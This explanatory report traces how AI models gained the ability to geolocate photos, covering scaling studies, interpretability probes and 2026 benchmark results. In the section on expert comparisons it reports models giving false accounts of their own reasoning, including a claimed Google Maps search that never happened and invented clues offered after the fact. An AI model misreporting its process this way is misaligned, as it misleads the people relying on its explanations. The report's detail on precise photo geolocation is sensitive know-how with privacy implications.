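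A newer experiment fits this expectation. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion unfiltered image-text pairs from the web. The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so a model with 1 billion pairs went through them about 100 times. The table gives the share of Dollar Street photos that a simple classifier assigned to the right place after training on ten labelled photos per place, and the models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

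| Model | Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B) | Dollar Street | 22.3% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Medium (ViT-L) | Dollar Street | 36.4% | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| Large (ViT-H) | Dollar Street | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Small (ViT-B) | ImageNet | 58.8% | 60.6% | 61.0% |
| Medium (ViT-L) | ImageNet | 68.8% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Large (ViT-H) | ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |

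For the large model, each tenfold increase in data added about 5.5 points on Dollar Street, which tests how well a model identifies where photos came from. On ImageNet, which tests how well it recognizes categories, the first increase added 4.0 points and the second, to 100 billion pairs, added only 0.7.

Results on GeoDE are less consistent. The large model's accuracy at naming countries rose from 43.1% to 49.8% and then to 52.4%, so the second increase in data helped less. The small model barely improved, going from 27.2% to 28.6% with 100 times as much data. A small model may lack the capacity to store rarely useful knowledge, in which case more data helps only when the model is large enough.

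Wang and colleagues also estimated the error each model would reach with unlimited training on the same dataset. They fitted curves of the form error = αx⁻ᶜ + ε, where x is the amount of training and ε is the error that would remain. For the large model on Dollar Street, the estimated remaining error was 61.0% with 1 billion pairs and 52.5% with 100 billion. Extrapolations like this are uncertain, but they suggest that more training on the same images can't replace training on new ones.

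### Removing captions and adding geographic ones

If captions teach models where photos were taken, a model trained on the same images without captions should learn less about location. Locatelli and colleagues approximated this test by comparing existing models trained on images from MetaCLIP, a public reconstruction of the kind of dataset used to train CLIP. Some models were trained with captions, using CLIP's contrastive method. Others were trained without text, using DINO, which trains a network to give similar outputs for different views of the same picture.

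The researchers again used a simple formula to estimate location from the models' internal activity, this time for landmark photos. They report R², the share of the variation in location that the formula accounts for. An R² of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average location.

For models trained with captions, R² was 0.53 at 87 million parameters, 0.70 at 300 million and 0.73 at 600 million. For models trained on images alone, it was 0.26 at 300 million, 0.39 at 1 billion and 0.56 at 7 billion. The largest image-only model therefore did about as well as a model one-eightieth its size trained with captions.

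The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the captioned models processed 12.8 billion examples, while the two smaller image-only models processed 2 billion and the largest processed 8 billion. Longer training probably accounts for some of the gap at 300 million parameters. It can't easily explain why the 7-billion-parameter model fell behind, since that model's training used more total computing power.

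Another image-only method, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture, reached only 0.14 at 1 billion parameters. The amount of geography a model learns without text evidently depends on the training method. With DINO, it also rises steadily with model size, so filtering captions may not be enough to prevent geolocation in a large model, which can learn geography from the images alone.

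Haas and colleagues did the reverse by giving CLIP extra training on Street View images with geographic captions, which produced StreetCLIP. They tested StreetCLIP and the original CLIP on IM2GPS3k, a set of 2,997 Flickr photos from 112 countries. Each model chose a country and then one of its 30 largest cities, and the city's centre counted as the guess.

The original CLIP placed 19.5% of the Flickr photos within 25 km, 34.0% within 200 km, 60.0% within 750 km and 78.1% within 2,500 km. StreetCLIP's extra training on Street View images added 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the distance, so nearly all of StreetCLIP's ability on these photos came from CLIP's general training. The gain would probably have been larger on Street View images.

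PlaNet, the specialised system from 2016, placed 24.8% of the same photos within 25 km and 48.4% within 750 km. CLIP placed fewer than PlaNet within 25 km, roughly the scale of a city, but more within 750 km, roughly the scale of a country.

### Whether the ability appeared suddenly

Developers get some warning of an ability when it grows gradually rather than appearing suddenly. Researchers have argued about which pattern is typical of large models, mainly using evidence from language models.

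*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects many examples, such as adding three-digit numbers, where models scored close to chance up to a certain size and then improved steeply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the improvement.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a five-digit answer earns a point only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, and its errors are independent, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The skill improves gradually, but the score starts near zero and rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial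 credit for nearly correct answers, most of the jumps disappeared. They also used strict scoring to produce apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any.

Wei and colleagues had already accepted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress. The disagreement is partly about which measure matters. A smooth curve for partial credit shows that nothing mysterious happened inside the model, but for someone who needs a correct sum, the tool still went from useless to useful. A forecaster would need to know how partial credit translates into correct answers to predict that change.

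Geolocation has the same problem, because threshold accuracy is an all-or-nothing score. A guess 1.1 km from the true location fails a 1 km test just as a guess on the wrong continent does. Suppose that the base-10 logarithm of a model's error in kilometres follows a normal distribution. If m is the median error and σ the standard deviation, then

share of guesses within r km = Φ((log₁₀ r − log₁₀ m) / σ)

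where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of the errors are between a tenth of the median and ten times the median. With σ = 2, the same share lies between a hundredth of the median and 100 times the median.

If the median error falls tenfold at each step, from 1,000 km to 100 km and then to 10 km, the values of z for a 1 km threshold are −3, −2 and −1, given that log₁₀ r is 0 and assuming σ = 1.

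| Median error | Within 1 km, σ = 1 | Within 1 km, σ = 2 | Within 750 km, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 0.1% | 7% | 45% |
| 100 km | 2.3% | 16% | 81% |
| 10 km | 16% | 31% | 97% |

In the σ = 1 column for 1 km, the model seems to have almost no ability and then suddenly gains it. With σ = 2, the same progress looks fairly steady. At 750 km, progress seems to be slowing down. Someone who saw only one column could easily misjudge the other two.

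Measured errors suggest that real systems are closer to the steady case at short distances. On IM2GPS3k, CLIP's results between 25 km and 2,500 km correspond to a σ of about 1.2 and a median error of roughly 450 km, but between 25 km and 200 km σ is closer to 2. The pattern is clearer in PlaNet's results on its own Flickr test, where the median error was a little over 2,500 km. With that median and σ = 1, only about 0.03% of its guesses should have been within 1 km, but 3.6% were, roughly 100 times as many. Photo collections include famous buildings, which a system can place almost exactly, and pictures with hardly any clues, so street-level accuracy can start to rise while the median error is still very large.

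The training experiments show no sudden jump in country-level accuracy. CLIP's accuracy rose by a few points from one ResNet to the next, and even the models trained on 15 million pairs were well above chance. In Wang and colleagues' results, the medium model gained nothing on Dollar Street from its first tenfold increase in data, but no model went from failure to success in one step. None of these experiments measured accuracy within 1 km across a range of model sizes, so they can't rule out a jump at street level.

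### What a forecaster could have known in 2021

The results OpenAI published with CLIP showed that general training on captioned images had produced some geolocation ability, and that larger encoders were better at it. Zero-shot accuracy on Country211 rose by 3.8 points from the x4 to the x16 ResNet, which used four times as much computing power. Radford and colleagues estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times more computing power to match the best specialised systems across their tests. That is about five fourfold increases, so if each added another 3.8 points, the x16 model's accuracy would rise from 24% to roughly 43%.

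This projection rests on two data points, and better designs could easily beat it; ViT-L/14 had already reached 32.7%. The trend was also not guaranteed to continue. Individual tasks did not always follow average performance, which Radford and colleagues described as a "smoothly predictable function of compute". Geolocation was one of the tasks that improved at each step, but accuracy on a test of counting objects fell from 28.1% with ResNet-101 to 17.0% with the x4 model and 17.6% with x16.

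Country211 could not show how close the guesses were. A model that correctly answers "Brazil" might be able to identify the street, or only the country. A forecaster needed the distribution of errors in kilometres. OpenAI had released CLIP's code and weights, and the IM2GPS3k photos had been available since 2017, so someone could have run a test like Haas and colleagues' two years before they did. It would have shown a general-purpose model beating PlaNet at country level, a stronger warning than a score of 20% or 30% on an unfamiliar benchmark.

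Even that test would not have measured much of what made later chatbots effective. CLIP picks from a list of places, and its scores didn't show how much a model might gain from reading a sign, recalling which countries use its language and zooming in on a number plate. A forecaster in 2021 had good reason to expect larger models to name countries more reliably, but little basis for predicting when one would identify a particular street.

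## Evidence from inside the models and from altered photos

Training experiments show what produces geolocation ability, but not what a trained model does with a photo. To find out, researchers have studied models' internal activity, altered the photos, and compared models' explanations with those of expert players.

A model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Researchers call one position in such a list a neuron. They can see what a neuron responds to by collecting the images that give it its highest values, but this doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on it. Probes use the whole list. For example, Locatelli and colleagues fitted simple formulas that estimate location from these numbers. If such a probe works on new examples, the numbers contain information about location, but the model may not use it.

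Researchers can come closer to showing what a model uses by overwriting part of its internal activity, or removing something from the photo, and checking whether the answer changes. But most alterations change several things at once. For example, software that paints over a tree also adds an unnatural patch. Asking the model which clues it used is much easier but less reliable.

### Region neurons in CLIP

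Soon after CLIP's release, Goh, Olah and colleagues examined neurons near the end of its image encoder, mainly in the x4 ResNet (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). For each neuron, they looked at the photos that activated it most, artificial images optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it when shown as pictures of text.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes region neurons, each of which responds to one part of the world. They react to the region's place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife, script and public figures, and to the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to their region on an unlabelled world map. The regions range in size from the Northern Hemisphere to the US West Coast.

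For 64 of CLIP's neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, the five words that drew the strongest response were all geographic. This count misses neurons that respond to words such as "hockey" (for Canada), so the team estimates that region neurons make up about 4% of the layer, or as much as 8% on a looser definition. Only about 4% of the region neurons concerned Africa, which has some 15% of the world's population. Africa has a similar share of the place names in public caption datasets, at 3.8%, although the captions CLIP was trained on may differ.

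Many other neurons responded mainly to a non-geographic subject but also responded to places. A neuron for entrepreneurship responded weakly to California on a map, and a neuron for cold responded to the Arctic. A neuron for immigration responded to Latin America, an association that is a stereotype rather than a useful clue.

The team also labelled more than 400 images that activated one of the Africa neurons to different degrees. Flags and country names produced the strongest responses. Medium responses were much more common and mostly reflected the ethnicity of the people in the picture. A model that relies on such a neuron could mistake a photo of a Ghanaian family in London for one taken in Africa.

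CLIP can locate some photos more precisely than its region neurons would suggest. OpenAI reported that when the researchers ran their own photos through CLIP, it often recognised San Francisco, and sometimes a neighbourhood such as Twin Peaks. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and the city did not break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay in a combination of many neurons, which a search through single neurons would miss.

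### Reading coordinates from internal activity

Probes can find information that is spread over many neurons. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied them to Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models that process only text. They fed in the names of 39,585 places and saved each layer's activity at the end of the name. With one row per place in the activity table A and the true coordinates in Y, they chose the weights W that minimise

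‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted coordinates. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

On places not used to train the probe, R² was 0.88 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.91 for the one with 70 billion. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network barely improved the results. For sites within New York City, R² was 0.22 and 0.36, so the models' representation of location was much weaker at the scale of a city.

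A probe could reach a high R² even if the model had no map and just one feature per country. The probe could learn from its training examples where each country lies and put every town at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right position relative to others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, because a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

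A follow-up, *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), probes language models with descriptions of places and finds the most precise location information in the later layers. In the earlier work on Llama 2, precision levelled off about halfway through the layers. The newer paper uses a neural network as its probe and a prompt that asks for coordinates, and either could account for some of the difference.

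The most thorough probing study of photos, by Locatelli and colleagues, sorted Flickr photos by content. R² reached about 0.8 for street scenes and landmarks and was lowest for close-ups of objects and food. For photos of signs and text, the probes recovered some location information from models trained with text but not from those trained on images alone, presumably because only the models trained with text had learned to read.

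These probes were still imprecise, with a median error on landmark photos of between 963 and 1,174 km for five of the better models. The median error was below 1,000 km in Europe for every model, and above 5,000 km in Oceania. A probe with an R² of 0.8 on a worldwide test can therefore be doing little more than usually finding the right part of the world.

The question asked with a photo also affects what a probe can find. When Locatelli and colleagues gave generative models a photo without any text, the probes stopped getting better at recovering location partway through the language model, and in Google's Gemma 3 they got worse in the later layers. When the researchers asked for the latitude and longitude, Gemma kept much more of the location information, and R² for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL rose as high as 0.88 on landmarks. Adding 20 random tokens to the photo had no such effect. These models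 apparently retain location information in later layers when the task requires it, which is some evidence that they use what the probes detect.

### Retraining CLIP on Los Angeles streets

Clues such as language and road markings can distinguish countries, but they are less useful within one city. For *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues collected 9,085 Street View images from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles: Downtown, Pasadena, Beverly Hills, Santa Monica, Hollywood, Long Beach, Venice Beach and Koreatown. They used 6,359 images for training, 1,363 for choosing the best version of each model and 1,363 for testing.

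The team compared CLIP's zero-shot answers with two simple readouts, which leave the image encoder unchanged, and three ways of retraining the encoder. One of the retraining methods was LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices throughout a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. The distance in the table is the average distance from each photo to the centre of the district the model chose.

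| What training changed | Accuracy | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 39.0% | 12.3 km |
| Scale and offset of the text scores | 41.5% | 12.3 km |
| A linear classifier on the encoder's output | 38.5% | 11.2 km |
| The encoder's last block and a classifier | 75.9% | 5.1 km |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 78.4% | 4.2 km |
| The whole encoder and a classifier | 82.1% | 3.9 km |

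The linear classifier's low score is poor evidence that CLIP's original features could not tell these districts apart. CLIP's zero-shot scores are a linear function of its image features, so a well-fitted linear classifier should at least roughly match them, and on Country211 such a classifier scored about ten points higher than zero-shot. The district classifier may have needed more training. Lee and colleagues caution that its low score does not mean CLIP lacks the information, and they call for stronger tests of the unchanged encoder.

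Retraining only the last block nearly doubled accuracy. The earlier layers did not change, so their output must already have contained the information the new last block used. CLIP had apparently been computing the relevant details and then discarding them, or at least storing them where the simple readouts missed them.

The retrained models' scores are probably too high, because the training and test images overlap geographically. The team downloaded four views in different directions at each point, then split the images at random without keeping each point's views together. As a result, 55.4% of the test images came from exactly the same coordinates as a training image, and 79.7% were within 50 metres of one. Only 277 test images were further away than that, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for them. The 76% to 82% accuracy therefore mostly measures how well the models recognise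 streets they have seen from another angle, and they could have memorised individual corners. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Removing parts of the photo

Lee and colleagues next used detection software to find text, vehicles, vegetation and sky in the test photos, and filled each in from the surrounding pixels. Removing vegetation changed 7.9% of the LoRA model's answers, and removing the sky changed 5.7%. Removing text changed only 1.8%, and removing vehicles changed 1.9%.

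Vegetation and sky usually cover far more of a street photo than a shop sign does, and painting over a large area may change an answer regardless of what the area showed. The researchers tried to account for this by also removing random areas of equal size, but they warn that differences in coverage and detection quality prevent a firm ranking. The effect of the sky may also come partly from the overlap. Views that Google's camera took from one spot probably share the same light and weather, so a model could match a test photo to a training photo by its sky without learning anything about Los Angeles.

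No single removal changed more than 8% of this model's answers, which fits the idea that models combine several partly redundant clues. That figure does not measure lost accuracy, because it counts every changed answer, including changes from a wrong district to the right one.

To test whether the retrained models relied on the layout of a scene, the team also cut photos into blocks 16 pixels wide and shuffled them. The retrained models changed 43% to 46% of their answers, compared with 11% to 15% for zero-shot CLIP and the simple readouts. The lower figures do not show that unmodified CLIP copes well with shuffling, because a model that gives the same one or two districts for most photos will seldom change its answer. Shuffling also reduced CLIP's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects from 89.7% to 33.9%, so it disrupts much more than geolocation.

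Heavy blurring and edge drawings removed fine detail but roughly preserved the layout. On edge drawings, the fully retrained model was right 38.3% of the time and zero-shot CLIP 21.5%. However, the retrained model kept only 47% of its original accuracy, compared with 55% for zero-shot CLIP. Retraining made the models more sensitive to how a scene is arranged, but the arrangement alone was still not enough to identify the district.

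### Explanations from experts and models

Models' explanations are easier to judge when compared with those of people who are good at the task. For *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) recruited three top GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, Radu Casapu. The players located 500 Street View scenes and recorded the evidence for each guess. All three did the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among them, which produced 800 explanations.

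The researchers then asked models to locate the scenes and explain their guesses. A separate comparison by a language model checked each point in a model's explanation against the expert's points, and each of the expert's points against the model's. The F1 score combines the two sets of results on a scale from 0 to 100. Two experts who explained the same scene scored 56.7 on average, because they often picked different clues.

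| Who explained the guess | Correct country | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Three expert players | 90.0% to 97.3% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | 64.4% | 22.4 |
| Language model told the location but not shown the photo | – | 18.1 |

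GPT-4.1's explanations were the closest to the experts', although it named far fewer countries correctly than the Gemini models. Qwen3-VL named the right country for nearly two-thirds of the photos, but its explanations scored only about four points higher than ones a language model made up without seeing the photos. Qwen3-VL must have got more from the photos than its explanations conveyed.

Many explanations were also false. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one photo in Ukraine and wrote that a search on Google Maps had confirmed the village, though it had no access to tools. It placed a Czech road in Germany because it treated a roadside post as exclusively German. Other explanations cited features found almost anywhere, such as a blue sky with white clouds. Models also missed small details that experts noticed, such as distant snow poles.

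James Hays, one of the researchers, suggested to Georgia Tech why invented details so often fit the correct country. In his view, a model first recognises a place such as Italy for many reasons at once and only then starts "hunting for evidence to support that". The results fit this account well, since a model that reasoned from false evidence should reach the wrong country more often. They do not establish it, because nobody removed the cited clues to see whether the answers changed. Experts may also justify their answers after the fact. Casapu describes working down from poles and roads to vegetation and architecture, but Talreja and colleagues leave the players' tacit knowledge for future research.

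The comparison is also an imperfect measure of explanations. An explanation can score poorly because it cites sound evidence that the expert did not mention. The judge's scores correlated at 0.69 with those of human graders. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have.

### Why the rankings of clues differ

The campaign group Privacy International analysed the reasons that models state for their guesses, and ranked buildings and signs above vegetation. Its report draws on *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), which tested 25 models on four sets of photos. The ranking is compatible with the Los Angeles experiment, where removing vegetation mattered more than removing text, because that experiment used different photos and measured the effect of removing features rather than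 the reasons models state.

A count of stated reasons measures how often models mention a clue. A model may cite a sign because it is easy to put into words, even when the rest of the scene would have led to the same answer. Few explanations are likely to mention the colour of the light, even if it influenced the guess. The instructions can also affect what models mention. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) sorts stated reasons into 12 categories, but it tells the models to act as competitive GeoGuessr players, who talk a lot about signs and roadside posts.

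More elaborate scoring does not fully solve this problem. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) had volunteers check 861 visual clues in 310 images. Models earned credit for each clue their reasoning used, with more credit for clues that should narrow the location more. But Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated those weights by judging how good an answer each combination of clues would allow. The researchers did not remove the clues from the photos, so the scores measure whether a model's written reasoning contains good evidence, not whether its answer depended on that evidence.

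Which clues are useful also depends on the geographic scale. A sign in Portuguese rules out most countries, but a sign in English does little to distinguish Pasadena from Santa Monica. Trees and gardens may differ more between those two cities than the writing does. The models also differ, since the Los Angeles study tested versions of CLIP on altered photos, whereas the stated reasons come from generative models that can combine a sign with knowledge learned from text.

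The two rankings do not conflict on buildings, because Lee and colleagues did not remove buildings or roads, since painting over such large areas could change the geometry of the scene. The experts in GeoRC cited infrastructure, such as poles and bollards, most often, with 941 mentions. They cited vegetation 797 times, architecture 404 times and language 218 times. Street View scenes often show a road with few buildings, so any ranking may depend as much on the mix of photos as on the model. A fairer test would remove equal areas of buildings, signs and vegetation from one worldwide set of photos and compare the effects with the models' stated reasons.

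### Whether location is a separate component

If location were a separate component, researchers trying to remove the ability could change that component without affecting the rest of the model's understanding of a photo. Some results suggest that it is separate. Locatelli and colleagues ranked the numbers in each model's internal lists by their weight in the probe and kept only the highest-ranked. The top 40% or so gave almost full accuracy. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, the top 10% gave 90% of the best result.

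Those few numbers may also serve other purposes, and the discarded ones may contain the location as well. The researchers therefore tried changing the location information directly. In the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model, they replaced the numbers most informative about location for one landmark photo with those for another. In one successful case, the model's description placed the Step Pyramid in Rome instead of Egypt.

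Such successes were rare. Across 208 pairs of photos, at most 11% of the descriptions gave the new location and kept the landmark's name, and that rate required replacing 60% of the numbers. The location changed less often when fewer were replaced, while descriptions tended to lose the landmark's name if the share was higher. Some descriptions mixed the two places, as in a "Taji Palace" in Rome. Replacing the same share of numbers led the model to place Cologne Cathedral in Paris but not the Eiffel Tower in Cologne.

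The 11% is a lower bound, since the scoring required exact names and counted even a small spelling error as a failure. The method also changed the activity at only one position in one layer, so the model could still use its unaltered activity for the rest of the photo. A more complete intervention might separate location better, but this one gives little reason to expect a clean separation.

The Los Angeles study provides another kind of evidence that geolocation relies on general visual features. When Lee and colleagues replaced the district names in CLIP's prompts with descriptions of architecture, vegetation and streets, zero-shot accuracy fell only from 39.0% to 36.2%. Assigning the descriptions to the wrong districts reduced accuracy to 11.2%, about the level of random guessing.

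A model's knowledge of location can probably be separated only partly from its other abilities, and more easily for large regions than for small ones. CLIP has some neurons devoted mainly to countries and continents, which researchers could find and suppress. To identify a city or neighbourhood, models seem to depend more on combinations of features they also need to describe buildings, recognise plants and read signs. All the internal studies used models whose weights were available to the researchers, so larger closed models could be organised differently. If they are organised similarly, suppressing the region neurons would leave most of the evidence for a precise guess intact.

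## Benchmark tests of general-purpose models

The strongest models are closed, so outsiders can judge them only by their answers. In a benchmark test, researchers show several models the same photos and measure how far each guess is from the true location. Tests from autumn 2026 suggest that the best models place roughly one outdoor photo in five within 1 km, and about half within a few tens of kilometres.

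### Accuracy without tools

Anthropic published the largest of these tests on 10 September 2026, as part of a study of military and intelligence targeting. The test used 6,000 photos from YFCC100M, the Flickr collection behind CLIP's Country211 test. Anthropic chose photos with precise coordinates, removed those that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups, and sampled the rest by continent. The models had no metadata, reverse image search or other tools.

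| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

The first four are Anthropic's own models. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so anyone can download and run it.

Mythos Preview's median error is about a fifth of Opus 5's, but its share of guesses within 1 km is less than six percentage points higher. Much of the improvement must have come at longer distances, from naming the right city or region where Opus 5 named the wrong one. In one example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 focused on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand and eventually guessed Melbourne and Wellington.

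Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km. That difference, which the medians don't show, matters most to a person trying to hide an address.

### The comparison with GeoGuessr players

Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. It compared them with human results that Haas and colleagues had collected from 458 GeoGuessr duels, because it had not measured how well people do on its own 6,000 photos. The median error was 151 km for players in the Champion Division (the top 0.01%), 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. Both Mythos models had a lower median error than the Champion Division, and Opus 5 was about level with the Master Division.

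The players were at an advantage, though, because they could turn around and move along the road in Street View, while each model got a single still picture. The choice of pictures may have helped the models, because people on Flickr often photograph sights and city centres, whereas a Street View car mostly records ordinary roads. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without giving people and models the same pictures. GeoRC used the same scenes for both, and the best models it tested named the right country about as often as the weakest of three top players.

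So the evidence supports calling the best models expert-level. "Superhuman" would need a contest on shared photos, preferably scored by distance.

### Photos that nobody had published

Flickr photos have been online for years, so a model may have been trained on them. Bellingcat avoids this problem by using its own unpublished pictures. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) describes Bellingcat's October 2026 test, which gave each model 52 such photos and asked for one pair of coordinates per photo. The test covered chatbot models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Moonshot AI, a commercial geolocation service called GeoSeer, and GeoCLIP, a specialised system built on CLIP.

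Bellingcat scored the answers in two ways. One was the GeoGuessr score, for which *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* gives the formula

points = 5,000 × exp(−d / 1,492.7)

where d is the error in kilometres. A guess 2,000 km out earns about 1,310 points and one 200 km out about 4,370. Below that the score hardly changes: 5 km earns 4,983 points and 500 metres earns 4,998. This suits a game played on a world map, but an investigator who has to identify a building cares a great deal about the last 5 km. Bellingcat therefore added a Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards every tenfold reduction in error equally, whether from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 metres.

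Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within 1 km, and the best of them placed more than half within 25 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. None came close to reliably finding the exact spot. A few answers were missing because GeoSeer refused four photos, Mistral's model refused one, Kimi K2.6 gave no coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on another.

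With so few photos, the results are imprecise. If a model gets 10 of 52 photos right, its true rate on photos of this kind could plausibly be from about 11% to 32%. For Anthropic's 6,000 photos, the margin is about one percentage point either way. The small test is still useful because its results resemble those of the large one, even though Bellingcat had made its photos harder than in earlier rounds.

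For *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻, the Chinese news outlet known in English as The Paper, ran an even smaller test using ten photos from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, with the coordinates removed. ChatGPT, running GPT-6 with web search, had a median error of 0.39 km and placed six photos within 1 km. With so few photos, two bad misses among those six could have raised the median to hundreds of kilometres. GeoSeer and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao were less precise on most photos but earned more total GeoGuessr points because they were more consistent. The fact-checkers ran each model once and warn that chance may have affected the results.

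The fact-checkers had also ranked the photos by expected difficulty. The one they thought easiest, a street beside the Los Angeles Hall of Justice with a clear bus-stop sign, came only seventh in the combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The photo they had ranked fifth proved the easiest, and all six systems placed it within 1 km of its true location. People deciding which pictures are safe to post may also misjudge what gives a location away.

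### Social media photos and street scenes

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested 25 models on four datasets in 2025 for *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. On GPTGeoChat, a set of photos chosen to resemble social media posts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of its guesses within 1 km of the correct location, a widely quoted figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo reached 60%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, reached 36%.

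GPT-4.1 was far less accurate on other pictures. It placed 19.1% of photos within 1 km on IM2GPS3k, the Flickr set on which Haas and colleagues had tested CLIP. On 500 street scenes from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 km. The gap between 61% and 11.6% understates the difference, because the 61% counts only photos placed within 1 km.

The researchers suggest that models recognise the places where people spend time better than places in general, but visible text may instead explain much of the gap. About 85% of the social-media-style photos contain text, and a legible restaurant name can be enough for a model that has learned the address. The 61% figure is best read as a result for photos with readable signs, many taken in American cities, rather than as the chance of locating a typical holiday photo.

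Street scenes also vary widely in difficulty. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 Street View panoramas, each joining views in four directions from a random point within 10 km of the centre of one of the world's 1,000 largest cities. The model placed 49% of them within 1 km of the true location and 81.7% within 25 km. Naming the right city was enough to get within 25 km, but a guess at the city centre would be within 1 km only about 1% of the time if the points were spread evenly. The model must therefore have recognised streets or signs in many of the pictures.

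The same evaluation found that errors tended to be either very small or very large. About half of Gemini's guesses were within 1.1 km, but its mean error was 141 km. The researchers attribute this to a model either finding one decisive clue or having to rely on vague ones. A model that recognises only Spanish colonial architecture may choose Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but is unlikely to choose a point 200 km outside one of them.

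Accuracy also varies by region. Qian and colleagues tested 13 models on scenes from online geolocation videos. The models scored 42.7% higher on scenes from YouTube, which were mostly in Europe and America, than on scenes from the Chinese site Bilibili.

Refusals also complicate the rankings. In the 25-model comparison, o3 failed to give usable coordinates for 33.1% of photos and o4-mini for 61.4%, often because they refused. This lowered their distance scores, and o3 placed only 37% of photos within 1 km on the set where GPT-4.1 placed 61%. Yet o3 had the highest average accuracy at naming cities (41.3%) and countries (77.5%), so ranking models by distance alone would understate its ability.

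### Systems built for the task

General-purpose models have overtaken many of the systems that researchers built specifically for geolocation. The best-documented recent example of a specialised system is Pinpoint (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It first compares a photo with 4.1 million geotagged Flickr images to draw up a shortlist of candidate locations. A second network then scores each candidate, partly by checking whether street views from nearby resemble the photo. The system returns the location with the best score, and the whole process takes about a tenth of a second.

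*Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for general-purpose models on the same 2,997 IM2GPS3k photos. The table combines the two papers' figures with the earlier result for CLIP.

| System | Kind | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | General | 19.5% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| PlaNet | Specialised | 24.8% | 34.3% | 48.4% |
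| GeoCLIP | Specialised | 34.5% | 50.7% | 69.7% |
| GeoRanker | Specialised | 45.0% | 61.5% | 76.3% |
| Pinpoint | Specialised | 47.4% | 63.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 51.2% | 64.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 56.5% | 69.4% | 81.4% |

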